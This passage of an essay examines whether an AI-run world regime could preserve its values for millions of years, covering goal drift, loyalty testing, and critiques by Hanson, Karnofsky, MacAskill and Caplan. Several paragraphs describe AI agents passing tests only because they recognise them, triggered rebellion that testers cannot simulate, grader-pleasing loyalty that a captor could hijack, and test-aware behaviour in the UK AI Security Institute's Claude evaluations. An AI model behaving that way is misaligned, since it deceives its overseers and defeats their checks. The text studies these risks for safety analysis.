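| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Extra copies are very effective at removing random mistakes, but they don't remove mistakes that all the copies share. Correcting random hardware faults this way also takes little extra computation, because the number of repetitions per step has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A calculation of a trillion steps therefore needs about twice as many repetitions per step as one of a million.

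Hardware faults are mostly independent, but a meteor that hits a data centre damages every machine inside. This is another reason for the regime to spread its copies around the world. The regime should survive most natural disasters better than people would. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption threatens civilization mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks the sun for several years and kills plants. Machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could outlast the dust, and germs could not infect them.

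### How learning can change a goal

Error correction keeps a program running as its designers wrote it, but it does not stop the program from changing its goals as a result of running correctly. A machine that pursues goals in the world has to learn facts and adapt to new problems, and what it learns might change what it wants.

A regime could easily keep an AI's goals fixed if the AI stored them in a separate file, which the regime could copy and protect. People seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can change them. Finnveden and colleagues think AI might be similar. Goals also refer to concepts whose meaning may shift. For instance, a regime with the goal of protecting people would have to decide whether an uploaded mind was a person, which its founders might never have considered.

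One proposal for limiting drift is to give most power to the machines that have changed least. When a difficult case came up, the regime would start a fresh copy of its original judge, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who could say directly what they had meant by the US Constitution.

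The ghosts would need a lot of briefing about the modern world, and whoever briefed them could influence their answer. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore start many copies of the judge and give them the evidence and arguments in different orders. If the copies disagreed only because of the order, the process would have failed by its own standards. Less-informed copies could also question more-informed ones. If a fresh copy heard an accurate summary of an experienced copy's plans and was confident that they broke a rule it never wanted anyone to break, the regime would have reason to suspect drift. But this test can reject real improvements, since a better-informed judge may have good reasons that a short summary doesn't convey.

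The regime could reset machines that did routine work to an earlier, well-tested state as often as necessary. Resetting researchers that often would be harder, because they would lose the knowledge they need to make discoveries. Copies that had spent less time on the subject could supervise the researchers and approve each new design before anyone used it. The regime would also keep retesting its agents in simulated crises, including some in which an agent had an opportunity to betray it.

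Agents might behave well only because they recognized a test. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the agent should be able to spot whatever would give the test away. Testers still couldn't simulate every situation. For example, an agent might plan to rebel only when it saw the factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to check but impractical for the testers to calculate. The regime could supervise agents whenever they received such an unusual input. It could also inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyal plans. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a regime willing to make large sacrifices could develop AGI it understood well enough to do this.

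A regime that already dominated the world would have an easier alignment problem than today's companies do. Its agents would need only human-level ability, and they could be slow and expensive because nobody could compete with them. Small differences between their values and the founders' might not matter much. But the regime would first have to reach that position, probably with help from machines it had not had time to test as thoroughly. And if such machines can suffer, resetting and interrogating them for millions of years could be a moral catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this danger but do not try to resolve it.

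### How well anyone can check loyalty now

Researchers are still a long way from verifying loyalty like this. In 2023 Finnveden and colleagues wrote that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about doing the same with other people. They mention a team at OpenAI that put a lot of work into understanding a small part of a neural network, and succeeded in great detail. People could not spend that long on every part of a large network, so they would need AI to do most of the checking, and they would then have to trust that AI.

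Training might also produce the wrong kind of loyalty. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. The two are hard to tell apart in normal training because they usually lead to the same behaviour.

An agent that only wanted to please its grader would be a serious problem for a regime that relied on retesting. It would pass the tests whatever the founders' values were, so passing would reveal little about what it would do if it thought nobody was grading it. Such agents might still serve a regime well while it controlled the grading, but anyone who captured the grading system, or convinced the agents that it had been captured, could take over their loyalty. Tests of current models raise a related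 doubt. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenario, the newer Claude models that attacked less often also said more often that they were being tested.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has examined how well one company can rule out disloyalty in its own models. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In October it reviewed Anthropic's later claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

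A review like this also covers only one model at one time. A dominant institution's agents would keep learning, so someone would have to keep checking them for as long as the institution lasted. Researchers may find better methods, perhaps with AI's help, but the arguments for a regime that lasts millions of years depend on methods that do not yet exist.

### How long a regime could last

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a regime could preserve information and that a dominant institution could prevent outside disruption. They are somewhat less certain that people could align AI with the regime's values and keep it aligned. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

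Their confidence also depends on the length of time. They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. Over billions or trillions of years, it would have to leave the Earth, and it might encounter aliens or physical events that nobody has predicted. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they believe the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent.

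If a regime faces the same small risk of fatal drift every year, that risk must be below about 1 in 1.4 million for the regime to have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, and below about 1 in 1.4 trillion for a trillion years. No test could directly measure a risk as small as the second, so the regime would have to rely on an argument for why drift could not happen, or on a way to notice drift and reverse it before it spread.

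Robin Hanson doubts that anyone will keep a regime's aims and agents fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he replies to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which suggests that immortal AIs could preserve their rulers' values indefinitely. Hanson points out that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. People change their values during their lives, and software that never dies still changes and decays. Hanson also doubts that future AIs will keep their values neatly separate from the rest of their thinking.

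These examples show that immortality alone will not guarantee stability. They are weaker evidence that a regime would fail if it tried hard to stay stable. Firms change partly because customers and competitors make them, and owners rewrite old programs because they want new features. No nation has had officials who could return to the exact state of mind they were in on their first day. MacAskill later suggested that even human rulers might eventually be able to make their beliefs and preferences permanent by modifying their brains. A religious zealot, for instance, could choose to become incapable of doubt.

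Hanson's other objection is that stable values matter globally only if their holder takes over the world. He finds only one way this could happen in MacAskill's book, a sudden explosion of ability in a single AI, and he considers it unlikely. This objection is about whether a singleton would arise, not whether it would last. But Hanson also expects any ruler of Earth to face competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, which would rule out a trillion years of unchallenged rule.

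Holden Karnofsky (2021) reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Weak point in "most important century"*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reconsiders the weakest parts of his earlier argument that advanced AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years. He thinks technology could remove several causes of change, including death, generational turnover, natural disasters and rulers' limited ability to monitor their subjects. His most extreme example is a virtual world of digital people that resets itself whenever some key feature changes.

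Karnofsky thinks military competition between societies is the cause most likely to persist. It might still end if one power became dominant, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack. If it continued, the future might still be grimly predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings taking over most of the galaxy. He says he is far from confident in any of this. His main doubt doesn't apply to a singleton, since by definition no other society could attack it. But its subjects could still compete with each other, and their values might change quickly even if the regime's did not.

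MacAskill has more recently argued that a regime doesn't need perfect stability at the start. A world government that was very likely to stay in power for 10 years might use those years to secure another 20, then use those to secure 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. A regime might pass the point of no return long before it had the technology to last forever.

Whether this works depends on how the risk of failure changes from one term to the next. If the regime has a 10 percent chance of failing in every term, it has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, and it will almost certainly fail eventually. If it starts with the same risk but halves it each term, it has about an 81 percent chance of never failing. Longer terms are therefore not enough. The regime also has to become safer faster than new dangers appear, and avoid early mistakes that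 later terms would preserve.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle a large part of how good or bad the long-term future turns out to be, reducing the expected variance in its value by about a third. He thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. He is not confident that the events he describes will happen, but in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over 1 in 3. A reader of the summary asked what would happen if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought one another. The outcome might then depend on something like natural selection, which is the same doubt Karnofsky raised.

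For tyranny in particular, Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He would lower this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 percent if only one remained. These numbers are guesses, as Caplan admits, and it is unclear which estimate fits a minimal singleton, under which many countries would still exist but none could resist the power above them. A tyranny could do enormous harm in much less time. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of its people.

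### Stagnation or self-improvement

A regime that fears drift can try to avoid whatever might cause it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if some argument kept changing its AIs' minds, the regime could build simple AIs to recognize the argument and keep it away from the others. It could also forbid its agents to investigate unnecessary philosophical questions. With enough power, it could extend that ban to everyone else and stop technological progress, so that it never had to apply its original values to anything new. An incoherent set of values could last this way as long as nobody examined it.

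Only a maximal singleton could impose such a halt, because it would have to control laboratories, universities and probably private discussion. It could also shape the people who might otherwise challenge it. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would have prolonged totalitarian rule much, because the real danger came from secret sceptics inside the party. He thinks brain scans that exposed them, or drugs and genetic selection that made people docile, would be more useful. MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens if it could design them to support it.

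Stagnation also makes a regime easier to run. Officials who try to allow only harmless changes have to predict the effects of each one, and some predictions will be wrong. As Caplan points out, a rule against all change is much easier to follow. When he previewed the chapter on Econlib in 2005, a reader offered ancient Egypt as an example of a state that had lasted thousands of years with little outside pressure. The example is imperfect, since Egypt went through civil wars, foreign conquests and many dynasties, but its way of life did change slowly by modern standards.

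A regime that prevented change to keep its aims fixed would deprive people of all future cures and discoveries, and would make any moral mistake by its founders permanent. It would also know less about the dangers it faced. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and subjects of totalitarian governments often hid bad news because reporting it looked disloyal. Loyal machines would not be afraid to report a problem, but if the regime hid unsettling information from them, it might hide warnings too.

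A regime that stops technological progress too early limits how long it can survive. Complex life on Earth will probably die out within 1 to 2 billion years as the sun changes, so a regime that wanted to outlast the Earth would first need to develop space travel. Finnveden and colleagues think it could then move to a few nearby solar systems, close enough for its parts to stay in touch. It could allow progress until it had the technology it needed and then stop, but it would have to get through the most unstable period before stagnation made it safer.

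A minimal singleton lets people keep inventing and arguing. To stay ahead of them, it has to improve its own AI or let stronger successors take over, and each upgrade could change its goals. This risk grows the longer progress continues. Suppose each upgrade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the goals in a way that nobody notices. A singleton that upgraded itself every year would have about a 37 percent chance of keeping its goals for 1,000 years, and almost no chance of keeping them for 10,000. If AI reached its limits after 100 upgrades, the chance would be about 90 percent, and upgrades would pose no further risk.

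The watchman could make each upgrade safer by keeping it small. Finnveden and colleagues describe a method in which many copies of the current AI examine a successor that is only slightly more capable and check each of its decisions. With more computing power, the copies might together understand what no single copy could. The method is harder to use in a hurry. If someone invented a weapon that the watchman couldn't yet detect, the watchman might have to accept a large, poorly tested upgrade or leave the world unprotected.

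A short mandate does have advantages. It contains fewer concepts whose meaning can shift, so the watchman's testers can examine more of the cases that matter, and it can tolerate more error. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction. It need not treat every borderline case exactly as its creators would, as long as it stops the flagrant ones and rarely interferes with normal life. A maximal regime trying to preserve a whole way of life would have thousands of concepts to protect, and a small change in its idea of a good education could affect everyone.

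But a short mandate doesn't reduce how much the watchman has to learn. To recognize threats, it must understand every new technology that might contain one, and to find conspirators, it may have to read the same political and philosophical arguments they do. It can't easily avoid ideas that circulate freely among the people it watches. All this learning makes its goals more likely to drift, though drift is easier to notice when the goals are few. Which effect is larger depends on whether future AIs keep their goals separate from what they learn, which nobody knows yet.

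Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those its founders endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. They also note that all institutions that reflected deeply enough might behave in much the same way, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. In that case, a regime could preserve unusual values only by refusing to reflect. A maximal singleton could prevent everyone from reflecting, but a minimal one could refuse only for itself, so its citizens might increasingly agree that its founders had been wrong.

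The watchman has one way to reduce its exposure without becoming maximal. Since it decides how capable other people's AI may be, it could slow AI development to give itself more time to test each upgrade, while leaving medicine, art and philosophy alone. The more seriously it took the danger of drift, the more it would have to slow AI. At the extreme, it would hold AI at a fixed level forever, as Tegmark's gatekeeper does, and its citizens would lose whatever stronger AI could have discovered.
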